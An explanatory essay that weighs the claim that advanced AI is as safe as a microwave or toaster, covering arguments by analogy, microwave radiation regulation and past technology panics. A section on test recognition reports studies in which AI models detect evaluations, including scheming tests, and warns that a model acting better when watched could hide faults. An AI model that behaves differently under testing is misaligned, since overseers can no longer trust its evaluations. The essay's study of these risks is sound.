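# Comparing advanced AI to microwaves and other ordinary machines: the argument that it is safe, and the case against it

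## What the comparison says

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines behave intelligently. In written testimony to the United States Senate, the computer scientist Russell (2023) said that the field's stated goal from its earliest days has been general-purpose AI, a system not limited to one kind of task. Some well-known people have warned that such a system could endanger humanity. In 2014, Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and the cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes both.

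The comparison is a common argument that advanced AI is safe, or no special danger, because it is a machine like a microwave or a toaster, and people live among machines without coming to much harm.

The best-known published version is Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which he put on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on 6 June 2023. He wrote that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will." He considers the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, meaning that it credits AI with a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, and that AI has no such history. He describes AI as mathematics and code on computers, which people build, own, use and control. Since AI is not alive, he argues, it has no goals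 and so cannot have the goal of killing anyone. He also objects that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and do not explain how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He compares the alarm over AI to earlier panics over electric light, cars and radio.

Andreessen compares AI to a toaster because both are inanimate, not because he thinks AI is trivial. He ranks AI with electricity and microchips, and probably above them, and he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world." Fortune (2023) reported that he accepted that AI may be the most powerful technology ever, but insisted that it is still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

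Two months later, in an interview with CNN (2023), the physicist Michio Kaku compared chatbots to another ordinary machine, calling them "glorified tape recorders." He said they take snippets of what people have put on the web, splice them together and pass off the result as new. He added that they cannot tell true from false, and that a human has to do that. Kaku was mostly arguing against the idea that chatbots are humanlike, but he also thought the public's anxiety about them was misguided.

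The microwave belongs to the everyday form of the argument, which people use in conversation and which seems to have no particular author. Robert J. Marks (2017) makes the opposite point in his essay *Not to Worry–AI Isn't Going to Take Over*, where he lists the microwave with the car and home electricity among technologies that brought threats when they were new. He is still reassuring about a machine takeover, because computers can only follow algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, and he thinks no algorithm can achieve consciousness or understanding. He adds that people should be very afraid if someone did build a humanlike brain.

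### Models, agents and three kinds of harm

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, starts with random numbers. During training, it receives the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for each word that might come next. The training program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more likely. After many rounds of this on a great deal of text, the model predicts well, and a model that predicts text well can also answer questions and write code. Developers then usually train it further, on examples of good answers or on scores for its own answers, to make the kind of answer they want more likely. Programmers write the training procedure, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model picks its words,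 and they cannot look those rules up in the code.

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop, with software carrying out the actions it outputs. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest train ticket to Leeds on Friday. The model first outputs a command to open a timetable site. A surrounding program carries out the command and feeds the page back to the model, which outputs another command. This repeats until the agent buys the ticket or stops without buying it. The same model can also be used in a chat window, where a person reads its output and decides what to do about it, instead of software acting on it directly.

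Worries about advanced AI include misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as a fraudster who has it write convincing fake bank letters. An accident is harm that nobody intended and that comes from a fault, a careless instruction or a mistake in use, such as when a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine and a nurse acts on it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them. An accident can turn into loss of control when stepping in no longer works.

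The comparison is mainly an answer to the fear of losing control. Andreessen accepts that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things, and his remedies for this misuse are existing criminal law and the use of AI for defence. Marks agrees with Musk that people might "produce something evil by accident," and he discusses HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that tries to kill the astronauts because they are interfering with its mission. Marks sees this as careless programming rather than rebellion, since the programmer failed to rank human lives above the mission. He may be right about the blame, but a system that its operators cannot stop would meet the definition of loss of control no matter who made the mistake.

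### How an argument by analogy works

Inferring that AI is safe because a microwave is safe is an argument by analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds among different things. Such a likeness prompts people to carry inferences from one case to the other. The philosopher Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the basic form of the argument: a familiar case (the source) resembles a less familiar one (the target) in certain known ways, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true, so the argument has to be judged by how strongly its premises support its conclusion.

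Bartha lays such arguments out in a table that he takes from the philosopher Mary Hesse. Filled in for the microwave, it looks like this:

| Microwave oven (source) | Advanced AI (target) |
| --- | --- |
| People designed and built it | People designed and built it |
| It runs on electricity | It runs on electricity |
| It is not alive | It is not alive |
| It is safe to have in the house | It is safe (the inference) |

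Hesse called the likenesses across each row horizontal relations, and the connections between one thing's features, down a column, vertical relations. Her causal condition concerns the vertical relations. In the source, the feature that the argument carries over must be causally connected with the shared features, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target. She also required that the target not be known to lack anything essential to the causal connection in the source.

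Sugar and salt show why the condition is there. Both come as small white grains, dissolve in water and stand in a jar in the kitchen, but only sugar makes coffee sweet. The argument from sugar to salt fails because the whiteness, the grains and the jar have nothing to do with sweetness. A similar argument in pharmacology led to a correct conclusion. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with chemical structures like that of morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also dull pain, and later tests on animals and people confirmed this. The features it shared with morphine, a chemical structure and an effect on the body, were of a kind that could well be related to pain relief.

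Bartha thinks that Hesse's condition is on the right track but too strict. It would exclude analogies in mathematics, which involve no causal relations. It would also exclude Benjamin Franklin's reasoning in 1749, when he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. Without knowing a mechanism, he guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and he wanted someone to test this by experiment. The similarities in an analogy must still be relevant, and adding more of them does not make them relevant. Bartha borrows an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but swans of one colour gathering in groups gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

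An analogy can also be read as a deduction with an unstated general premise, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle. If P is the shared feature and Q the inferred one, the unstated premise is ∀x(P(x) → Q(x)), meaning that whatever has P has Q. The argument is then that a microwave has P and is safe, whatever has P is safe, and AI has P, so AI is safe. Whether this argument works depends on what P is. P cannot be "is a machine", because some machines, such as chainsaws, are dangerous. People who make the comparison must have something narrower in mind, and their writings contain four candidates.

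### The four arguments

The data argument is based on the fact that AI computes. Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other, which takes input, processes it and generates output. Kaku's comparison to a tape recorder makes much the same point.

1. An AI model takes in data, processes them and puts out data, such as text, images or numbers.
2. Processing data harms no one by itself. Harm begins only when some person or some other machine acts on the result.
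3. Therefore an AI model harms no one by itself.

The toaster remark itself contains the no-wants argument.

1. A thing will act against people only if it wants something, such as survival or power, that sets it against them.
2. Only living things want anything.
3. AI is not alive.
4. Therefore AI wants nothing, and it will not act against people.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, disputes the second premise. He thinks that a machine can acquire the will to survive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). One version of the argument omits the premise about life. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, distinguishes things that are dangerous from things that can merely cause damage. By its definition, a dangerous entity must settle on a goal and plan a series of sub-goals. Before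 moving from one sub-goal to the next, it has to know that it has achieved the first, so it must be able to tell what is true. According to the article, large language models cannot do this (Kaku makes the same point), so they cannot carry out a plan to harm anyone.

The tool argument shifts the focus from the machine to its users. The historian Yuval Harari said on television that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant.

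1. AI is a tool, which people build, own and use.
2. The people who use a tool decide what it does, and they can stop it.
3. Therefore people decide what AI does, and they can stop it.
4. Therefore any harm that comes from AI traces back to what people chose or failed to do, as with other tools.

Last comes the track-record argument, which needs no view about how AI works.

1. People feared that earlier technologies, among them electric light, the car and radio, would ruin society or destroy the world.
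2. Those technologies proved safe.
3. AI is one more new technology that people fear.
4. Therefore AI will probably prove safe as well.

The conclusion is only probable because it is an inference from past cases to a new one. Andreessen himself qualifies the second premise. He says that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not mean there is nothing to be concerned about.

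People draw two conclusions from the comparison. The weak one is that advanced AI brings no new kind of danger. It may do harm, perhaps a lot, but through misuse and accident, as other machines do. The strong one is that advanced AI is safe. The weak conclusion doesn't imply the strong one, since nobody expects a car to turn on its driver, yet cars kill people every day. The weak conclusion is easier to support, because one of the textbook guidelines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an analogy is more plausible the weaker its conclusion. Marks draws only the weak conclusion. He rules out a takeover but still wants companies to answer for what their AI does. Andreessen's position is less clear, because his passage on misuse fits only the weak conclusion, while elsewhere he calls the spread of AI "far from a risk that we should fear."

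The four arguments also differ in how much they would prove. Even if every premise of the no-wants argument is true, it rules out only an AI that turns on people for reasons of its own, and a machine that wants nothing can still have an accident. The last step of the tool argument allows for misuse. Only the other two are arguments for safety in general, and the data argument covers only an AI model taken alone, while the track-record argument would show only that AI is probably safe. The everyday remark about the microwave usually sounds like the strong conclusion, that AI is safe, because people trust a microwave enough to let their children use it.

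## What makes a microwave oven safe, and whether AI shares it

A microwave oven produces radiation strong enough to burn its user. It is safe because engineers put barriers around the radiation source and the law sets a standard those barriers must meet. By Hesse's causal condition, this safety carries over to AI only if AI shares whatever makes the oven safe.

### Shielding, interlocks and a leakage limit

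The radiation in a microwave oven comes from an electron tube called a magnetron. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has regulated the ovens since 1971, explains the physics to consumers in *Microwave Ovens*. The microwaves bounce off the metal walls and heat food by making its water molecules vibrate. They are non-ionising, meaning they do not have enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, so they do not carry the same risks as X-rays. But they heat flesh the same way they heat food, and at high levels they cause burns and cataracts.

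The oven therefore has to keep the waves inside. The metal box reflects them, and the window in the door has a mesh with holes about a millimetre across, according to the safety-testing company UL. The waves are about 12 centimetres long, so very little gets through. Opening the door also trips switches called interlocks, which cut off the microwaves.

Section 1030.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products* sets the legal limits. Before sale, an oven may leak no more than 1 milliwatt per square centimetre at any point 5 centimetres or more from its surface. After sale, the limit is 5 milliwatts. Every oven needs at least two interlocks, and at least one must be out of reach of any part of the body and of any object with a straight length of 10 centimetres. No single broken part may disable all the interlocks. If a required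 interlock fails, a monitor must shut the oven down until someone repairs it. Testers measure the leakage at full power with a beaker of tap water inside, both with the door closed and with it in any other position that still lets the oven run.

Leaked radiation also weakens with distance. The FDA puts the level 20 inches from an oven at about a hundredth of the level at 2 inches, as the inverse-square law predicts for ten times the distance. Someone standing 20 inches from an oven that leaks at the 5-milliwatt limit would receive about 0.05 milliwatts per square centimetre.

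The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968 gives the U.S. government the power to set these limits. Under the Act, manufacturers must certify that their products meet the standards and report any radiation defect that affects safety. Tran (2006), in *The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968*, traces the law to colour televisions. In 1967 General Electric recalled 90,000 sets that it believed were giving off too much radiation, and the hearings that followed soon widened to other products.

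### The scare of the 1970s

The first oven standard took effect in October 1971 and was soon publicly disputed. In April 1973 Consumers Union, publisher of the magazine Consumer Reports, tested a set of ovens and declined to recommend any of them, because they all leaked some radiation and, in its view, nobody had shown what level was safe. According to Tran, the FDA replied that a ban on all leakage would also rule out electric shavers and food mixers. It also accused the magazine of confusing the radiation at the oven with the much smaller amount that reaches a person.

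Consumers Union tested 16 models for its next report, *Is Microwave Leakage Hazardous*, in June 1976. Under the official test conditions, none leaked more than 0.5 milliwatts per square centimetre, half the limit for a new oven. The testers then ran the ovens empty at full power, with paper towels caught in the door so that it closed just enough for the oven to run. One model leaked more than 20 milliwatts, the most their meter could measure, but none of the others leaked much more than 5. By then regulators had tightened the interlock rules, partly because Consumers Union had shown that some approved interlocks were easy to defeat. They had also ordered a warning label, partly in response to its petition.

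Brodeur (1978) went much further in *Microwave Ovens*, suggesting that oven owners might be test animals in a vast biological experiment. He wrote of dozens of reported injuries, including cataracts and sterility, whereas the FDA said that nobody had documented an injury from an oven that met the standard. Both could be right, because some ovens did not meet the standard. Brodeur described the recall of about 36,000 General Electric ovens that officials suspected of leaking too much radiation.

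The worst fears did not come true. Tran reports that a quarter of American homes had a microwave by 1983, and at least three quarters by 1990. The FDA now describes radiation injuries from ovens as very rare and attributes them to unusual circumstances or improper servicing. Most injuries are burns from hot food, liquids and containers. The FDA also says that less is known about exposure to low levels of radiation. So the critics overestimated the danger, but some of their tests made the ovens safer. Makers and regulators spent years looking for hazards in the ovens that people trust today.

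### Seven features of a safe oven

Testing and regulation worked well on the oven partly because of the kind of machine it is. The table lists seven features that helped, and compares the oven with a conventional program (such as payroll software), a chatbot and an AI agent.

| Feature | Microwave oven | Payroll program | Chatbot | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed function | Heats what is inside it | Calculates pay | Answers almost any request | Attempts almost any task its tools allow |
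| Bounded energy | Limited by the magnetron and the socket | Reaches only the accounts it is connected to | Puts out only text, but to many people | Reaches whatever its tools and permissions reach |
| Written specification | Yes | Yes, in the code | For the training, not for the answers | For the training and the tools, not for the choices |
| Parts whose behaviour engineers understand | Yes | Yes, line by line | Only partly | Only partly |
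| Tests that carry over to use | Yes | Mostly | Less surely, as users ask new things | Less surely still, as its own actions create new situations |
| Failures that stay local | Usually one kitchen | Usually one company | Every copy has the same flaw | Every copy has the same flaw, and its actions can affect other systems |
| No response to being tested | None | None, unless a programmer writes one | Can often recognise a test | Can often recognise a test |

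The payroll program does fairly well by this standard. It can go wrong, but a programmer can trace a wrong payslip to a line of code and correct it. If "machine" meant only ovens and programs like this one, the comparison would be a reasonable argument.

The closest software equivalent to the oven's limited energy is a limit on what the software can access and change. If the train-ticket agent has a payment card with £100 on it and no other permissions, its worst mistake with the card costs £100. If the same agent can also read its owner's email and change files on an office network, it can do much more damage, even though the AI model is the same. Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that people decide these permissions. An AI model would share more of the oven's features if people confined it to one task, gave it no tools and checked its output. But that is an argument for building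 AI in a particular way, and Andreessen expects AI to control almost everything. A system with that job would have neither a fixed function nor narrow limits on what it could affect.

Microwave ovens and AI models differ in how far a failure can spread. An FDA notice describes an oven in which a loose connector became welded to the terminal next to it, which bypassed all the safety interlocks and allowed the oven to run with its door open. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and regulators concluded that the incident was isolated. The fault was serious, but investigators could trace it to the loose connector, and the other ovens did not share it. Copies of an AI model all contain the same numbers, so if one copy responds badly to an unusual request, the others will tend to do so too. A correction can also reach every copy at once, if someone has noticed the fault and knows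 how to correct it.

### Why trained behaviour differs from specified behaviour

An oven's designer decides what the machine should do and chooses parts that do it. An AI developer instead decides what to score, and training adjusts the model's numbers until the score is high. The resulting behaviour can differ from what the developer wanted, even if the training program has no bugs.

One reason is that the score has to be something a computer can measure, and what people want is often hard to measure. The developer therefore uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A social media company may want to show people posts that they are glad to have read, but it can easily count only clicks. In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argues that social media algorithms have learned to get more clicks by manipulating what people prefer.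 Russell writes elsewhere that it is difficult to specify objectives "completely and correctly" in real applications.

A perfect measure would not solve the whole problem, because different internal rules can earn the same score. In an interview with Aventine, Russell gave the example of a vision system for cars that seems to recognise stop signs but is really responding to something in the background. Suppose that a developer trains such a system on 1,000 photographs. Half of them show a stop sign, and all of these were taken at junctions. The other half have no sign, and all of these show open road. The system could learn either of two rules:

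- Rule A: answer "stop" if there is a red octagon with the word STOP on it.
- Rule B: answer "stop" if there is a junction.

The score is the share of photographs that the system gets right. Rules A and B give the same answer for every photograph in the set, and both score 100%. Training depends only on the score, so it gives the developer no assurance that the system has learned A. Which rule it learns may depend on which is easier to learn. Testing the system on 200 new photographs from the same collection doesn't help, because both rules get all of those right too.

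If road workers put up a temporary stop sign on an open stretch of road, a car that has learned to stop at stop signs will stop, but one that has learned to stop at junctions will drive on. A developer who knows about this problem can fix it by adding photographs of signs away from junctions and of junctions without signs. Somebody has to think of the problem first, though, and the system may also have learned to rely on other features, such as the height of the pole or the colour of the sky. A careful team might find most of these in a vision system for stop signs. But a chatbot or an agent takes on so many kinds of task that nobody could list all the ways in which the rule it learned might differ from the intended one.

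### AI models that recognise tests

The federal leakage test, which is run with a beaker of water in the oven, works partly because the oven behaves the same way during the test as in ordinary use. Conventional software can cheat on a test, but only if people write it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars, the subject of a scandal in 2015, had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had put that behaviour in the code, and investigators could look for it there. An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

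*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 AI models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting a tie as half. On this measure, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found that the best models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks, using a different set of 1,000 transcripts.

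These figures measure what AI models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or what they do with the answer. Many of the test transcripts were short, quiz-like questions, which may be easy to spot as tests, so models might recognize more realistic tests less often.

There is also some evidence about whether models recognise tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming (secretly working against its developers). According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the model often understood exactly what such a test was for. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can also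 recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often recognition occurs.

Developers would depend less on tests if they could look inside an AI model and see which rules it had learned. This is the aim of interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers do. One of its tools is the linear probe. A model computes long lists of numbers while it reads a text, and researchers look for a weighted sum of these that is high for one kind of text and low for another. Nguyen and colleagues, whose 2025 work Li and colleagues describe, built probes that could detect whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was treating a text as a test. Other groups have strengthened or suppressed such signals, and the model's behaviour on matters of safety changed. This is real progress, and it suggests that recognising a test affects what an AI model does. But a probe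 finds something that researchers already know to look for. It does not list everything the model has learned, so it would not have alerted the developer of the stop-sign system to junctions unless the developer had already suspected them.

A good result on a safety test is weaker evidence about an AI model than about a microwave oven, because a model that behaves well only in tests would get the same result. It is still evidence, and most test results probably carry over largely to ordinary use.

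### The calculator comparison

Some people compare AI to a pocket calculator instead of a microwave. They argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about either. In his 2019 article, Russell lists this among arguments that "hardly merit refutation," and he does not refute it there. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of his book in Physics Today, also treats the argument as easy to answer, although the reviewer thinks that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about more immediate problems, such as unjust algorithms.

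The argument is right that superhuman ability is not dangerous in itself. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, and it is harmless. But it is harmless because it has one fixed function, which its designers fully specified, and making it a thousand times faster would not make it more dangerous. People who worry about advanced AI are worried about general ability, which includes planning and persuading.

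Arguing against a different claim, Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, yet survive only because humans allow it. Humans' broader abilities give them a great deal of power over chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees' advantage in one ability does not change that. The calculator is also better than people at only one kind of task, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about a machine that is better than people at most things. Russell's main complaint about the sceptics is that they have not explained why such a machine would stay under human control, and comparing it to a calculator does not provide that explanation.

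### LeCun's turbojet argument

Yann LeCun makes a better argument, based on engineering. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but disagrees with both about the danger. In a statement quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying today about controlling superhuman AI to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. He expects AI to become safe the way cars and aircraft did, through "a process of iterative refinement." He says mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

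In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without a test flight. He said that imagining hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail is much easier than designing one that works reliably. He plans to build AI with fixed objectives as guardrails, so that it cannot produce an output that breaks them. He thinks writing these objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

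This argument depends only on engineers being able to make AI safe step by step, even if AI is not yet like a microwave. The microwave's history supports that idea. Consumers Union showed that some approved interlocks were easy to defeat, regulators tightened the rules, and by 1976 door seals and interlocks had generally improved. LeCun is also right that it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work.

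The usual reply is that this process needs failures that people survive. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that aviation became as safe as it is now by trial and error, and that thousands of passengers died along the way. After each crash, engineers were still alive to study the wreckage and change the next aircraft. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct the design and try again. The two sides therefore disagree about LeCun's premise that mistakes will not wipe out humanity, and the history of jets cannot settle it because no jet could have done that.

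A defender can answer that small failures will come first. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes this argument from a conversation with the AI researcher Rohin Shah: AI systems will probably fail in ways that do not kill everyone before they fail in ways that do, and people will presumably learn from it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is not guaranteed, since nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a future system might fail. Small failures still seem likely to come first, and AI agents have already had some. But people learn from a failure only if they notice it and can find its cause. This was easier with a welded connector than it is with a trained model, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could hide the faults testers are looking for.

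The comparison with 1920 also bears on when to start work on AI safety. Russell asks his readers to imagine an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long the work will take as well as on when the danger arrives. If making AI safe takes decades of refinement, as making airliners safe did, that is a reason to start early.

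LeCun's guardrails are meant to give AI some of what the oven has, limits that engineers specify and build in. He proposes them for a kind of AI he wants to see built, and does not claim that today's language models have them. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that models that produce text one word at a time are uncontrollable, but he is calm about them because he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. He told TIME that making more powerful systems safe was an engineering problem "that we haven't even begun to solve," because nobody yet had a good design for such a system.

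## Whether earlier false alarms show that this one is false

The track-record argument depends only on how often people have been wrong to fear a new technology, not on whether engineers can make AI safe.

### Why the record looks reassuring

In 2023, Hinton, Bengio and other AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later the computer scientist Andrew Ng replied in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers. He respected the signatories but struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. He also agreed with Andreessen that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. Ng took his examples from the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old warnings about new things. People once feared that novels would corrupt the young, that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.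 They called the car "the devil wagon" and thought it was on a mission to destroy the world.

Scientists shared some of the old fears. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a 1941 article by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans had owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Teenage aggression continued, and people now blame it on video games and YouTube.

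Orben thinks these panics follow a cycle. A new technology spreads, and people connect it with an existing social problem, such as youth crime. Politicians gain attention by opposing it, then pass the question to scientists. The scientists begin almost from scratch, because they have no general theory from studying the last technology. Before they reach a firm answer, a newer technology appears and people worry about that instead.

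There is also some evidence that people fear new technologies more than familiar ones. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. Socrates complained that writing would make learners forgetful, which hardly anyone says now. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes similar "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade in the same way.

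This is a better argument than a list of silly predictions, because it explains why people would be afraid of AI even if AI were harmless. But it does not show that AI is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a technology is dangerous, given that people fear it, is

P(danger | fear) = P(fear | danger) × P(danger) / P(fear)

If people fear every new technology, then P(fear | danger) and P(fear) are both 1, so P(danger | fear) equals P(danger), and the fear is not evidence of either danger or safety. It would be evidence of safety only if people feared harmless technologies more often than dangerous ones, which Orben does not claim.

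Orben's account also gives reason to doubt that the end of a panic shows a technology was safe. She writes that evidence did not calm the public in any of the cases she discusses, from radio to social media. People moved on to the next technology, and they would have done so even if the old one had been doing harm. Most of her cases are about what children do in their free time, so they have little to do with whether a machine can escape its operators' control. Orben also warns that someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology.

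### What the coffee example could prove

One version of the track-record argument shared online is that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and therefore AI will be fine. This fails as a proof because one mistaken fear does not make all fears mistaken. But intelligent people find it persuasive, so it is worth looking for a better argument behind it.

People who cite earlier false alarms might mean that most technologies turn out well, but some of their examples, such as overpopulation and global cooling, are not technologies. They might instead mean that predictions of doom always fail, because the world is still here. But the warnings about coffee did not predict the end of the world, and some warnings of mass death, such as those before the Second World War, were right. The world's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record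 a human extinction. Smaller disasters and near misses are a better guide because they leave witnesses.

Read more modestly, the coffee story shows that people who predict harm can be wrong. This refutes only those who are certain that AI will be a disaster, and few people are. People who worry about AI sometimes make the same kind of argument. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This episode shows that an eminent scientist can wrongly call something impossible, but not that superhuman AI is possible.

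The most promising reading is that coffee is supposed to remind people of a long list of groundless fears. The argument then depends on how long that list is compared with the list of dangers that people ignored, which includes tobacco and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. One more example barely helps, since everyone already knew that some fears were groundless. It helps even less if the person arguing went looking for it. Someone who searches a hundred cases for a false alarm and finds one has shown only that there was at least one in the hundred. (Coffee is an awkward choice in any case. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in the coffee houses of Paris before 1789.)

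Defenders have a good reply to this. Most people cannot check a technical argument about AI, and they find clever cases both for and against disaster convincing. They can sensibly ask how predictions of this general kind have turned out, just as most people delete an email promising them a fortune without working out how the fraud operates. It also makes sense to be suspicious when the person raising the alarm is selling the remedy.

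Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, answer Alexander's objections to this sort of reasoning by comparing accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom. This is the right method, because a list of mistaken warnings alone cannot show how they differ from correct ones. One of their criteria for a legitimate concern is that it has a solution people can act on. That criterion seems doubtful, because a danger can be real before anyone knows what to do about it. People worried about AI have also proposed plenty of remedies.

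Ng wrote that the current fear of AI is more intense than the fears in his other examples, and that it "has buy-in from prominent scientists." Preston and Wertham were also experts, but on children, whereas Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology they are warning about. Genetic engineering is probably the best precedent for the argument that AI is safe. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to some of their own experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Regulators later relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. So people who work on a technology can overestimate its dangers. But the biologists found this out by doing the experiments carefully, with physical and biological containment.

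### Alarms that were right, and alarms that people acted on

The Pessimists Archive is a poor sample of warnings in general because it collects absurd ones and is unlikely to include those that came true. Even Ng's short list includes a mixed case, the car. Cars have not destroyed the world, but more than a million people die on the roads every year. Whether the car "proved safe" depends on whether it is judged against the wildest prediction or by the number of deaths.

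Several ordinary products did great harm before people stopped using them:

- Asbestos was a cheap, fireproof building material. Its fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer that has killed hundreds of thousands of people, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.
- Oil companies added lead to petrol from the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned about the exhaust soon afterwards, but drivers went on using leaded petrol for decades.
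- Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a safe sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects.
- Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators, and people in the 1930s had good reason to think them safer. In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

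People were as comfortable with these products as they now are with microwaves. A machine or material becomes familiar when people stop worrying about it, whether or not it is safe. These cases do not directly refute the track-record argument, since it is about technologies that people feared, and few people feared thalidomide. But they do show that the public can trust something dangerous as well as fear something safe.

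In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed "regulatory false positives", cases where a government acts against a risk that turns out to be minor or non-existent. They wanted to balance the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a large collection of case studies, most of them about warnings that people ignored. According to Irish Environment, they accepted only four of the 88 as false positives: swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. In about 30 of the others, the scientific evidence pointed to a real risk.

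Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but that probably isn't the true rate of false alarms. If it were, the track-record argument would be very weak. Cambridge Network published a critic's objection that the definition is too narrow. A case counts as a false alarm only if regulators took preventive action and scientists now have high confidence that the risk is low. The fear of brain fever in lifts would not qualify unless a regulator had acted on it. The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but thought that the criteria were questionable and that many highly uncertain risks were labelled "real". The agency's collection is also selected, with the opposite bias to the Pessimists Archive, so neither gives the proportion of alarms that turn out to be false.

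A warning can also look false because people listened to it. Passenger lifts became safe after Elisha Otis built a brake that caught the car if its rope broke. Consumers Union's complaints about microwave ovens led to better interlocks. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, delayed approval of thalidomide because she was not satisfied with the evidence of its safety, and few American children were harmed. If every country had refused the drug, people might now think that overcautious officials had kept a useful medicine off the market.

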